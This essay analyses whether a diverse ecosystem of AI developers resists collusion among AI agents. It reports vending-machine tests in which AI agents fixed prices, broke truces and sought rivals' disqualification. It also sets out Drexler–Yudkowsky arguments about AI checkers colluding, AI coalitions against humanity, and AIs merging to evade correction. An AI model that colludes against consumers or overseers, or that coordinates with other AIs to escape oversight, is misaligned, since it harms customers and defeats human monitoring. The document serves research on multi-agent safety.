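# Does a diverse ecosystem of AI developers resist collusion better than a concentrated one?

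## What counts as collusion, and against whom

Collusion among AI agents is cooperation between AI systems that benefits them, or the goals they pursue, at the expense of someone outside the arrangement. The textbook victim is a customer who pays a rigged price. Such collusion has become a practical concern because businesses have started to give AI systems decisions that competitors could rig together. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) notes that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. It is less obvious than it seems that agents from many different AI companies would find it harder to combine against outsiders than agents from one or two, and a small experiment with vending machines suggests why.

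In July 2026 Andon Labs, which tests how AI models behave when left to run a business, published the results of a contest between Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each model ran a simulated vending machine on the same busy tourist street in San Francisco for a simulated year and tried to make more money than the others. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the test, adds that the agents could email one another under human names. They knew their rivals were AI models but not which model used which name.

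All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and the others agreed. According to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the $2.14, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a fine or a disqualification.

That cartel did not last, but others did more damage. In an earlier Andon Labs test that Futurism covered, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3. The July episode was not isolated either. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. At one point Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against such agreements,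 but it later moved towards similar schemes.

Whether one company or five trained the agents makes no difference to a customer paying $3 for water, but it matters to someone trying to prevent the cartel. Three copies of a single model might have trusted one another and kept to the $2.15 price floor, while five different models might have included one that refused to join. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its competitive games, whereas its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. The comparison is rough because Opus 5.5 played only four such games, against different rivals, but it suggests that a new release from one company can change how willing a whole population of agents is to collude.

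### Agents, developers and outsiders

An *agent* is a running AI system that acts over many steps, for instance by reading email, ordering stock and setting a price. Many agents can be copies of one model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that software is so easy to copy that a company can spread the cost of training one system over millions of running instances. A *model family* is the set of related models that one company releases under one name, such as Claude, GPT or Grok. The *developer* is the organisation that trains a model and controls its updates.

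Businesses often use agents that another company developed. Two competing shops can both rent agents that run on GPT, so the agents work for rivals but share a developer. Fish and colleagues used this arrangement in their main pricing experiment, where GPT-4 set prices for both firms.

An *outsider* is anyone who is harmed by collusion but takes no part in it. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) names market competitors, consumers and society as possible victims. The agents' owner can also be an outsider. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of agents that share a task, treats collusion as a coalition of two or more agents steering the group towards their own objective, hidden from the designer, so that the group does worse on its intended objective. Overseers can be outsiders as well. Several AI safety proposals have one AI system check or attack the work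 of another, and Hammond and colleagues warn that these may fail if the two learn to cooperate.

Besides harm to someone else, older definitions of collusion usually require secrecy, an intention to work together, or a broken rule. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026), for example, starts from a coordinated departure from rules or norms. These conditions don't fit AI well. Hammond and colleagues note that it may be hard to attribute intent to a simple trading algorithm, and that existing law may not cover what such algorithms do together. Under a definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, discussed in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. This definition requires neither secrecy nor intent.

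This broad definition also covers some conduct that nobody wants to stop. For example, two delivery agents that pool their routes and cut their costs will take business from a third. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation the boundary problem, and list it as an open problem. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* lets the platform operator decide what counts as harm, which works when the operator is the victim or at least neutral, but works badly for a price cartel, where the businesses that operate the agents keep the proceeds. The broad definition is still more useful for comparing many developers with few, because it can be applied without first working out what an agent was thinking. But whether conduct came "at the expense of an outsider" will sometimes be a matter of argument as well as measurement.

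### Cooperation seen from outside

For the agents on the street in San Francisco, the $2.15 floor was a cooperative project that required communication, some trust, and a way to detect and respond to breaches. Idowu and colleagues list conditions that make collusion easier in human markets: a small set of actors who meet repeatedly and can observe each other, clear mutual gains, monitoring that catches cheats, and credible punishment. Almost none of these conditions are specific to crime, and a fishing village that wants to preserve its fish stock needs much the same ones.

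Whatever helps agents cooperate can also help them collude. For example, open data on prices and contracts helps expose corruption, but Idowu and colleagues explain that it also lets cartel members check whether they are all keeping to the agreed price. In one shipping case, the European Commission made companies stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices because the announcements let them signal increases to one another. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The first two are failures to cooperate, and a remedy for either may make collusion more likely.

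### Within one developer, or across several

*Within-developer collusion* is collusion among agents built on one developer's models. A *cross-developer coalition* includes agents from two or more developers. The vending cartel of July 2026 was a short-lived cross-developer coalition. The two GPT-4 sellers were a case of within-developer collusion, if their conduct counts as collusion.

Spreading the same number of agents over more developers reduces the opportunities for within-developer collusion but adds opportunities for cross-developer coalitions. Twenty agents form 190 possible pairs. If one developer trained them all, all 190 pairs are within that developer. If five developers each trained four, 30 pairs are within a developer and 160 are between developers. Opportunities for within-developer collusion fall by more than four fifths, while cross-developer pairs rise from zero to 160.

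How the split affects the outsider's risk depends on how readily agents from different companies collude. If they never do, the largest possible group of colluders falls from twenty to four. If they collude as readily as copies of one model would, the risk is unchanged.

The claim that "diversity prevents collusion" is unclear until someone specifies the kind of collusion. It could mean that no single developer's agents are numerous enough to do much harm by themselves, or that agents from different developers will fail to combine. Evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. The two cases also differ in who remains outside the collusion. When one developer's agents collude, agents from other developers may still notice it, report it or undercut them. When every developer's agents join the coalition, only people and whatever simpler tools they have remain outside it.

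Agreements among the companies are a separate matter from collusion among their AI agents. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products. The complaint contains no leaked emails and calls the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". If the allegation is right, executives made that agreement, and it is not evidence of what Claude and GPT would do if they met in a market. Conversely, agents from all four companies could fix prices or hide each other's mistakes without any of the companies knowing, and the companies might be among the victims. An agreement among developers could even work against collusion among their agents,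 for example by committing the developers to share evidence of misconduct.

### The donation game

Much of the theory of cooperation rests on a simple model, the *donation game*. Two players meet once. Each decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to help. Helping subtracts *c* from the helper's payoff and adds *b* to the other player's, where *b* is larger than *c*. Helping is called cooperating, and not helping is called defecting. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with player A's first in each pair.

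| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Either way, A gains exactly *c* by defecting, because A avoids the cost of helping. B faces the same choice, so two players who each look after themselves both defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had helped. The donation game is therefore a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known model of a conflict between individual and joint interest.

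Keeping to an agreed price floor resembles helping in the donation game. An agent that holds at $2.15 gives up the sales it could win by undercutting, and its rivals benefit because they keep their customers. Sol defected when it cut its price to $2.14. The comparison is approximate, because the gain from undercutting in a real market depends on what the others charge, while a helper in the donation game always gives up the same amount. The vending agents also met again every day for a year, so Sol defected even though its rivals could retaliate.

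The table leaves out the customer. To include one, suppose each act of help takes *h* from an outsider. When both agents cooperate, they gain 4 between them and the outsider loses 2*h*, so the three together are worse off if *h* exceeds 2. Under the broad definition, it is collusion even when *h* is smaller, because the outsider still loses. Most writing on the donation game treats cooperation as desirable and asks how to get more of it. But when cooperation harms an outsider, a mechanism that helps the players cooperate also makes collusion against the outsider easier to sustain.

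The argument for defecting also assumes that A can learn nothing about B's choice from its own. That is doubtful if A and B are copies of one model. Hammond and colleagues describe *superrationality*, Douglas Hofstadter's name for reasoning in which a player expects a sufficiently similar opponent to make the same choice it does. Only two outcomes are then likely, 2 each or 0 each, and cooperating looks better even in a single meeting. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because A's choice still does not cause B's. If agents do reason this way, copies of one model have a reason to cooperate that agents from different developers have only to the extent that their models are similar. The agents in the July vending test could not have relied on this reasoning with much confidence, because the human names hid which model was which.

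### Collusion with and without messages

In *explicit* collusion, the parties communicate. In the simulated market of *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, for example, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to set price floors. In *tacit* collusion, the parties only watch and match each other's moves. The pricing agents studied by Fish and colleagues could see each other's prices but not exchange messages, and they still kept prices above the competitive level. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will stay clear for AI, since two systems can also behave in a coordinated way because of a common cause. Shared training would be one such cause.

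### The kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether more developers would mean less collusion. Arguments and mathematical models identify conditions under which cooperation spreads or breaks down, but many of the models describe evolving populations, and their assumptions may not fit software that a company can copy and update at will. Experiments test how actual AI models interact and can vary who trained them, but they usually use small games with instructions that the researchers wrote. Incidents from real deployments are more realistic, but they are few and include only what somebody noticed. Measurements of the industry, such as how concentrated it is and how similar its models are, can show how much diversity exists today, but not whether diversity reduces collusion.

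## The arguments for and against diversity as a safeguard

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has long argued that people could use very capable AI systems safely by making different systems check one another. He made his argument about collusion in section 20 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In a 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he recalls that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish the idea.

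Suppose AI systems answer questions far better than any human expert, but people cannot tell whether the answers are honest. They could ask a second system to check the first one's answers for faults. A common objection is that the two would collude, with the second approving the first one's deceptions. Drexler replies that this depends on how people set the systems up, and he lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The 2019 report has five pairs, and a 2022 version added the pair on communication.

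| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | Collusion works even if some refuse | Collusion fails unless everyone joins |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Communication | Any pair can exchange information | Information flows only through limited channels |
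| Repetition | Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions that others mostly cannot observe |
| Common knowledge | Everyone knows that these conditions hold | Actors lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Suppose one AI system writes a program and hides a back door in it, and five other systems inspect the program. A single honest report is enough to expose the back door. The five have little reason to stay silent if their developers trained them on different data and rewarded them for finding faults. They cannot agree to stay silent if they cannot exchange messages. And if each sees the program once and keeps no memory of earlier cases, one inspector cannot later reward another for staying silent. Drexler points out that engineers can meet this last condition with almost no extra effort, because they can run the same fixed model afresh on every problem.

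Drexler argues against the view that advanced AI systems will collude however people arrange them, and claims only that some arrangements resist collusion. When he posted the 2022 version online, one reader objected that copies of a model might collude, that models on the internet can communicate freely, and that language models learn from much the same text. Drexler answered that these examples show only that some arrangements would fail, which he had never denied. For some purposes, he would treat several copies of a model as a single source of information. His answer is logically sound, but it doesn't address what happens in an arrangement that nobody designed.

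A market of rival companies is mostly an arrangement of that kind. Adding developers makes the agents less similar, at least if their training differs, but it does not by itself change how often they meet or what they can say to each other. The vending machine agents of July 2026 came from three developers, yet they met every day, saw one another's prices and could send email. Their objectives were also opposed in a weaker sense than Drexler has in mind. A system rewarded for exposing faults gains whenever it exposes one, whereas a rival seller gains from breaking a cartel only if undercutting pays better than staying in.

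His point about defectors carries over better, since GPT-5.6 Sol broke the $2.15 price floor without help. His advice also applies directly where one organisation chooses both the worker and the checker, as when a bank buys its trading agent from one developer and its auditing agent from another.

The number of actors is a less reliable guide. The 2019 report states that the potential for successful collusion falls as the number of actors rises, while the 2022 version says only that more actors "can" make it harder. One reader noted that autocrats purge their inner circles to keep them small, since a plotter can more easily find enough allies for a coup in a large circle. The cases differ because a coup needs only some of the circle to join, while hiding a back door requires every inspector to stay silent.

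### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, replied to Drexler in 2022. He argued that if twenty systems much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating than by all defecting, it is hubris to think that people can make them defect, and that the systems might find a strategy nobody had thought of. But the two players in the donation game also do better if both cooperate, and each still gains by defecting. The shared gain gives the systems a motive to look for a way to cooperate, but Yudkowsky would still have to explain how they would find one.

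Yudkowsky also held that AI systems can cooperate without wanting similar things. Suppose two systems each want sole control of the world's resources, and each values control at 1 and anything else at 0. If they don't act together, humans will switch both off. If they overpower the humans together and then toss a coin for control, each gets an expected value of 0.5 instead of 0. The gain disappears only if each hates the other's victory as much as it values its own, because the coin toss is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as being switched off.

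This part of his argument seems right, and it weakens a common intuition about diversity. Different developers may well produce agents with different goals, but those agents can still gain from a deal. Yudkowsky accepted that systems with exactly opposite goals might defect against each other, but doubted that anyone could control the goals of present-day neural networks that precisely. Another participant thought it would be easy to reverse a trained system's objective.

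Yudkowsky suggested that the systems could come to trust one another if each modelled a range of minds that the others might have, and cooperated if it expected enough cooperation in return. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, an online essay, defends a similar view using *logical decision theory*, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a reasoning procedure that other agents may also be running. This is close to the superrational reasoning that could lead two copies of a model to cooperate. The essay extends it to agents that are not copies by arguing that there is a best action for a given goal and situation, so reasoning procedures should become more alike as they improve.

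The essay compares the systems to two suspects who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi without discussing it. A third suspect, whom they know less well, tells a different story and looks like a liar. Humans would be the third suspect, because they could not reproduce the AI systems' reasoning to tell which of the systems' promises to trust, and the systems would have trouble predicting humans. Yudkowsky added that if people could check an AI's reasoning well enough to trust its promises, they could negotiate with a single AI and would not need several to watch each other.

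The argument is weakest when it is extended from copies of one system to systems that differ. Two chess programs can agree on the best move after searching for it in quite different ways, and agents with different goals may not agree on the best action at all. Drexler thought that systems clever enough to infer the existence of others like themselves would also infer the existence of systems unlike themselves, including some whose job was to catch them, and would therefore see deception as risky. The outcome thus depends heavily on how similar the agents are and how well they can recognise the similarity.

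The two men disagreed less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky could believe that people might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but asked what good that would do if someone built stronger ones six months later. Drexler proposed using the weaker systems in the meantime to design and build defences that would limit the effect of whatever the stronger ones planned.

### Humans as coalition partners

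Several people in the same discussion questioned the assumption that AI systems would choose one another as allies. The earlier example of two rivals for the world's resources can be extended by counting humanity as a third player that could also end up in control. If any two players can defeat the third and split the prize, an alliance is worth 0.5 to each member, whoever its partner is. These payoffs give an AI no reason to prefer its rival to humans as an ally. It could help humans against its rival, provided that humans still had enough power to be worth helping.

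Some systems might also be partly aligned, sharing some human interests. One participant imagined two AIs that both want to preserve humans, but one wants to remove their pleasure and the other wants to increase it. The natural compromise is to preserve humans and leave their pleasure alone, which is better for people than what either AI wants. A reply to *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* predicts that partly aligned systems would unite around humanity as an obvious common cause, and that the rest might form an opposing coalition.

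The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a numerical version of this hope in a draft on whether one or many superintelligent systems will shape the future. They suppose that each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single system dominates, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned, while in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be aligned and could speak up for people. With twenty independent systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If all twenty are copies of one model and share its values, the chance is still 10%. This supports having several developers, but on average only two of the twenty independent systems would be aligned, and two may not be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that humans could become civilian casualties if the systems fight.

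Conflict among the AI systems could break up a coalition against humans. If two systems each seek total control, they will turn on each other once they have won. The weaker one should anticipate this and may do better by warning the humans. But a coalition only has to last until it has defeated its opponent. The Soviet Union and the Western Allies, for example, defeated Germany together despite distrusting each other.

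Humans can also use courts and contracts to commit themselves to paying an AI that informs on others, whereas AI systems that plot to seize power must break the law together and then rely on each other to share the proceeds. But people may not want to offer much, and a modest reward would not satisfy an AI that wants a large part of all future resources. People may also be unable to judge a technical accusation by one AI against another, though they would have less trouble with plain evidence, such as a record of an AI trying to copy itself out of its developer's computers. Because such evidence can make an informer useful even if it isn't trustworthy, Yudkowsky's claim that humans cannot verify an AI's reasoning does not rule out an alliance.

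### Coordination at low cost

AI systems might still prefer one another as partners because dealing with one another is easier. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, raised a version of this idea in a mailing-list message, *trade or merge?* (2008). Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which requires them to bargain and enforce contracts, or merge, which makes it harder to keep managers working for the owners. Dai suggested that merging might suit AI systems much better than it suits companies, because two AIs could create a third to act for both.

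A later discussion gives an example of the problem that merging would solve. Country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, at a cost of $1 trillion to each side. Both would save money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B on nine of the ten numbers. But if A loses the roll, nothing stops it from going to war anyway, so B's chance of being conquered rises from 90% to 99%. B therefore has good reason to refuse. If the two countries could build a successor that pursued a fixed mixture of their goals and give it all their resources, neither country would be left to break the agreement.

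In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argued that AIs that can merge would not need the laws that protect human property. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that robots would use those same laws to keep the peace among themselves, so that people could live comfortably on their savings. Dai also argued that an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down could probably not merge with one that refuses correction, so the systems that people control best might be excluded from the most profitable partnerships.

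There are good reasons to doubt that merging will be easy. Neural networks may have no separate, readable list of goals to combine. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs coordinating by reading each other's code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. Commenters on Dai's post added that software is harder to punish than a person with a body because it can copy itself and hide. They also suggested that AIs may vary more than humans do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. Coordination could also improve gradually, which would give people time to notice. But none of this shows that AIs will always be worse than humans at making deals.

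A historical analogy in the same discussion does not involve merging. European powers fought each other constantly, yet more or less peacefully divided much of Africa and Asia between them. Colonised people who expected the rules that Europeans applied to each other to protect them too would have been disastrously wrong. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* turns this into a story about a tribe that tries to play two colonising nations against each other. The nations hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but they also meet each other far more often. The tribe makes a secret offer to one nation, which hints at the offer to gain an advantage over its rival. The rival learns of the offer and makes a better one than the tribe could.

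The analogy shows that enemies can exclude a third party without sharing any goals or secretly reading each other's minds. It is less clear that AIs from different developers would have the same advantage over humans. They can exchange messages much faster than people can read them, which the analogy depends on. But humans have control over the agents that the tribe lacked over the two nations. They choose where the agents run and what channels they use, and Andon Labs could see its vending agents' plans as well as their offers.

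### The King's College London proposal

Researchers led from King's College London argue that perfect alignment is impossible for sufficiently general AI (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, 2026). Their proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. They therefore recommend a population of competing agents with different, partly human-friendly goals, which they call *agentic neurodivergence*. If one system began to behave harmfully, the others could counterbalance it (King's College London, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, 2026).

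The impossibility result does not establish that part of the proposal. Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove useful properties of particular programs. And if nobody can guarantee how one agent will behave, there is no guarantee that several agents will counterbalance one another.

The team's 2025 preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, offers a more direct argument: the probability that all agents become harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. If each has a 50% chance of becoming harmful, the probability is about 3% for five agents and one in a million for twenty. The preprint assumes that the agents are independent and have unrelated objectives. If there is even a 10% chance that a shared flaw makes all of them harmful, no number of agents brings the total risk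 below 10%. Agents that collude are not independent either, so the calculation already assumes there is no collusion, which is the point in dispute.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had language models debate ten ethical topics, such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth, and analysed 1,029 comments. A human expert tried to provoke the commercial models into extreme positions. Two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, did the same in separate debates among open models, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers tracked changes in opinion with a score that combined the meaning, complexity and emotional tone of each comment.

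The commercial models seldom changed their positions, and their comments fell into at most five clusters of meaning. The open models changed positions often, and their comments fell into more than twelve clusters. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues regard this variety as a source of resilience. However, the two groups also had different provocateurs. The open models had two instead of one, which the researchers say probably explains some of their extra variety.

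The experiment also measured persuasion, not collusion. The models had nothing to gain from a secret agreement and no outsider to exploit. Being easy to persuade could even make collusion more likely, since an agent that others can talk out of a harmful plan may also be easy to recruit into one. In the preprint, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, two of the open models, agreed strongly with the provocateurs and seldom disagreed with them, which is a weakness in an agent that needs to refuse invitations to collude.

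### Predictions that evidence could check

A trend in collusion as models become more capable would be better evidence in this dispute than a failure to collude among today's models, because Yudkowsky already allowed that weaker systems might not cooperate. If Yudkowsky is right, agents from different developers should get better at colluding as they become more capable, and their disadvantage compared with copies of one model should shrink. Drexler would expect that people could keep collusion rare, even among very capable systems, by limiting the systems' messages, memory and knowledge of one another.

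Researchers can vary those conditions one at a time. If Drexler is right, preventing agents from sending messages should reduce collusion substantially. If agents can coordinate by working out what the others will think, as logical decision theory suggests, blocking messages should matter less as the agents improve. Researchers can also measure whether a model predicts another developer's model better than a human does. Both the alibi analogy and Yudkowsky's case for leaving humans out require that it does.

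The hope for an alliance with humans can also be tested. An experimenter could offer agents a reward for reporting a proposed deal to a human and see whether agents from another developer take the reward more often than copies do. To test the King's College London proposal, it would be useful to compare mixed and uniform groups that face the same provocateur and can earn a real reward by joining in at an outsider's expense.

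## Competition between groups and cooperation inside them

Drexler and Yudkowsky disagreed about agents that work out what other agents will do. Evolutionary theorists use a simpler model, in which each individual has a fixed strategy and successful individuals leave more copies of themselves, and ask which strategies become common. In one large, mixed population playing the donation game, defection wins because defectors always earn more than the cooperators around them. The outcome can change if the population consists of competing groups, which the agents of rival developers loosely resemble.

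*Multilevel selection* acts simultaneously on individuals within groups and on groups competing with one another. In 2006 the mathematical biologists Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak published a model of it simple enough to work through by hand. The model gives a reason to expect that having more developers could increase at least one kind of collusion.

### Groups that grow and split

The population consists of *m* groups with at most *n* members each. Individuals play the donation game only with members of their own group. At each step, one individual from the whole population reproduces, and individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to be chosen. The offspring inherits its parent's strategy and joins its parent's group.

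When a birth takes a group over its limit of *n*, a random member of that group usually dies. With a small probability *q*, the group instead splits in two and a randomly chosen group dies out, which keeps the number of groups constant. Cooperative groups split more often because their members reproduce faster, and no separate rule favors them.

Suppose a group of ten contains five cooperators, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 as in the earlier table. Each cooperator has four cooperators among its nine partners, so its average payoff is 3 × 4/9 − 1, or about 0.33. Each defector has five and doesn't subtract *c*, so its average payoff is 3 × 5/9, or about 1.67. Defectors do better, so they will probably take over this group. But groups of cooperators outcompete groups of defectors, because their members get 2 each instead of 0.

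### Where the threshold comes from

To find out which effect is stronger, suppose a single cooperator appears in a population of defectors. For cooperators to take over the population, its descendants must first take over its own group, and that group's descendants must then replace every other group. If groups split very rarely, one type takes over a group long before the next split, so almost every group contains only cooperators or only defectors. The chance that cooperators take over the whole population is then the chance that the first step succeeds multiplied by the chance that the second does.

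The calculation also requires weak selection, which means that payoffs change reproduction only slightly. Let an individual with payoff *p* reproduce at a rate proportional to 1 + *wp*, where *w* is small. If *w* were zero, the cooperator would take over its group with probability 1/*n*. But each cooperator earns *c* + *b*/(*n* − 1) less than each defector in the same group, whatever the mix. The second term is there because cooperators help everyone in the group except themselves. This disadvantage lowers the probability to about

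(1/*n*) × [1 − (*w*/2)(*b* + *c*(*n* − 1))].

In the second contest, members of a cooperative group each earn *b* − *c* more than members of a defecting group. The probability that one cooperative group replaces all the others therefore rises from 1/*m* to about

(1/*m*) × [1 + (*w*/2)(*b* − *c*)(*m* − 1)].

A mutant that had no effect on payoffs would take over the population with probability 1/(*nm*). Selection favours cooperation if the cooperator's chance is better than that. Multiplying the two expressions and ignoring the tiny term in *w*² gives the condition

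(*b* − *c*)(*m* − 1) > *b* + *c*(*n* − 1),

which, for more than two groups, is the same as

*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/(*m* − 2).

When there are many groups, this is close to the simpler 1 + *n*/*m*. With only two groups, the condition cannot hold, however large the benefit. Even when weak selection favours cooperators, a lone cooperator among 120 individuals will still die out about 99% of the time.

### Dividing 120 agents

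The table shows what happens when 120 agents belong to different numbers of equal groups.

| Groups | Agents in each | *b*/*c* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | no ratio is enough |
| 3 | 40 | 41 |
| 4 | 30 | 16 |
| 6 | 20 | 6 |
| 12 | 10 | 2 |

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.001, a cooperator in one of three groups of 40 is 2.1% less likely than a neutral mutant to take over its group. If it does, its group is only 0.2% more likely than a neutral mutant's to take over the population. With twelve groups of ten, the cooperator is only 0.6% less likely to take over its group, and its group is then 1.1% more likely to take over the population, so selection favors cooperation overall.

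Those cases differ in both the size and the number of groups. Shrinking the groups from 40 agents to ten while keeping three groups would lower the threshold from 41 to 11. Increasing the number of groups from three to twelve while keeping 40 agents in each would lower it from 41 to 5. So more rival groups make cooperation easier to sustain even if the groups do not get smaller. The simplified formula understates this effect when there are few groups, giving a threshold of about 14 instead of 41 for three groups of 40.

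If each group represents one developer's agents, adding developers makes agents from the same developer more likely to end up cooperating with one another, which favours within-developer collusion. This drawback of diversity has to be weighed against the drop in pairs of agents that share a developer, from 2,340 with three groups of 40 to 540 with twelve groups of ten. If the benefit-to-cost ratio is above 41, selection favours collusion under both arrangements, and the smaller groups are probably safer. If it is between 2 and 41, selection favours collusion only with twelve groups.

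All this depends on whether AI agents multiply and displace one another in a similar way, which is a separate question. The assumptions of weak selection and rare splitting seem less critical. *Multilevel selection in multitype populations* (de Azevedo-Lopes and Traulsen, 2026) reports simulations of a later version of the model, with stronger selection, randomly drawn payoffs and up to 120 individuals of 1,000 possible types, divided into two, three, four or six groups. As the number of groups rose, the types that earned most when playing against their own type became more common. This happened whether groups split rarely or every time they overflowed, although the effect levelled off after a few groups when group size was held constant. These types are not quite the same as cooperators, but they do well among their own kind, which is roughly what a within-developer cartel needs from its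 agents.

The intensity of competition matters as well as the number of competitors. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (Cooney, Levin and colleagues, 2022) models the limit of very many large groups, where one group can copy another's mix of strategies. Cooperation survives only if competition between groups is strong enough relative to competition inside them. In a donation game where a cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff to give another player 3, and every mix is equally common at the start, the relative strength must exceed 0.5. At a strength of 1, the average payoff settles at 1, half the payoff under full cooperation, and at a strength of 4 it reaches 1.75. A dozen developers whose agents never displaced each other's would therefore create no such pressure towards cooperation inside groups.

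### Migration

Traulsen and Nowak also let an occasional newborn move to another group. The approximate threshold then becomes

*b*/*c* > 1 + *z* + *n*/*m*,

where *z* is the probability of migration divided by the probability of splitting, or roughly the number of migrants for each split. For twelve groups of ten, the approximate threshold is 1.8 without migration, 2.8 with one migrant per split and 6.8 with five. A benefit three times the cost is enough in the second case but not in the third.

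Migration hurts cooperation because a defector that joins a cooperative group can exploit its new neighbours and has a better than average chance of taking over, while a cooperator that joins a group of defectors has a worse than average chance. Borrowing strategies between developers could have a similar effect, so keeping developers strictly separate might make each one's agents more cohesive.

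Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, found that much the same condition holds for a wide range of life cycles, including one in which all adults die at once and every group divides in every generation. The result depends on whole groups competing with one another at random. If individuals instead compete with their neighbours for places, the extra offspring that helpers make possible crowd out the offspring of other helpers. In some life cycles this cancels the benefit of helping entirely.

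### Group selection or kin selection

Traulsen and Nowak attributed the spread of cooperation to group selection, which they regarded as a distinct process. Lehmann and colleagues disputed this, arguing that group selection is *kin selection*, in which a helping trait spreads because the helper's relatives are likely to carry it too. This idea is usually stated as Hamilton's rule: selection favours help when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of helper and recipient. In the splitting model, each group's members all descend from one ancestor by the time the group divides or a migrant arrives, so relatedness in the contest between groups is 1. Starting from kin selection, Lehmann and colleagues derived the same inequality as Traulsen and Nowak.

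Biologists still disagree about whether group selection and kin selection are equivalent. Most consider the two theories formally equivalent, according to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016), but some critics object that kin selection cannot keep track of groups that split and die out at irregular times. *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (van Veelen, 2020) argues that some group selection is not kin selection, and that Hamilton's rule sometimes predicts the wrong direction of change. Outright rejection of the equivalence is rare. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies, of which 68 discussed the issue. Twelve affirmed the equivalence without qualification, three rejected it, and 53 took positions in between. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, November 2026) defended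 the standard kin selection approach against a proposed replacement.

Both sides derive the same threshold, but the kin selection account makes it clearer which similarity matters. Kramer and Meunier explain that helping individuals who lack the helping trait is a losing strategy, even if they resemble the helper in every other way. Two agents that share a developer, a writing style and most of their training would not count as kin for this purpose if one cooperated and the other did not.

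### Coalitions as groups of groups

Traulsen and Nowak pointed out that their model extends to more than two levels, so that groups can belong to larger groups. A cross-developer coalition is one such larger group. Suppose each developer's agents act as a single unit, which either gives up some of its own payoff to help its coalition partners or does not. The same formula applies one level up, with *n* as the number of developers in a coalition and *m* as the number of rival coalitions.

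Twelve developers in four coalitions of three would need a benefit more than 2.5 times the cost. In three coalitions of four, they would need a benefit more than 5 times the cost, and in two coalitions of six, no benefit would be enough. No benefit would be enough for a single coalition of all twelve either, because it would have no rival to displace. Competition between groups could therefore help keep each of several rival blocs of AI agents together, but it does not explain the coalition that worried Yudkowsky, in which all AI systems combine against humanity. That coalition would need some other support, such as repeated dealings or the kind of mutual prediction he described.

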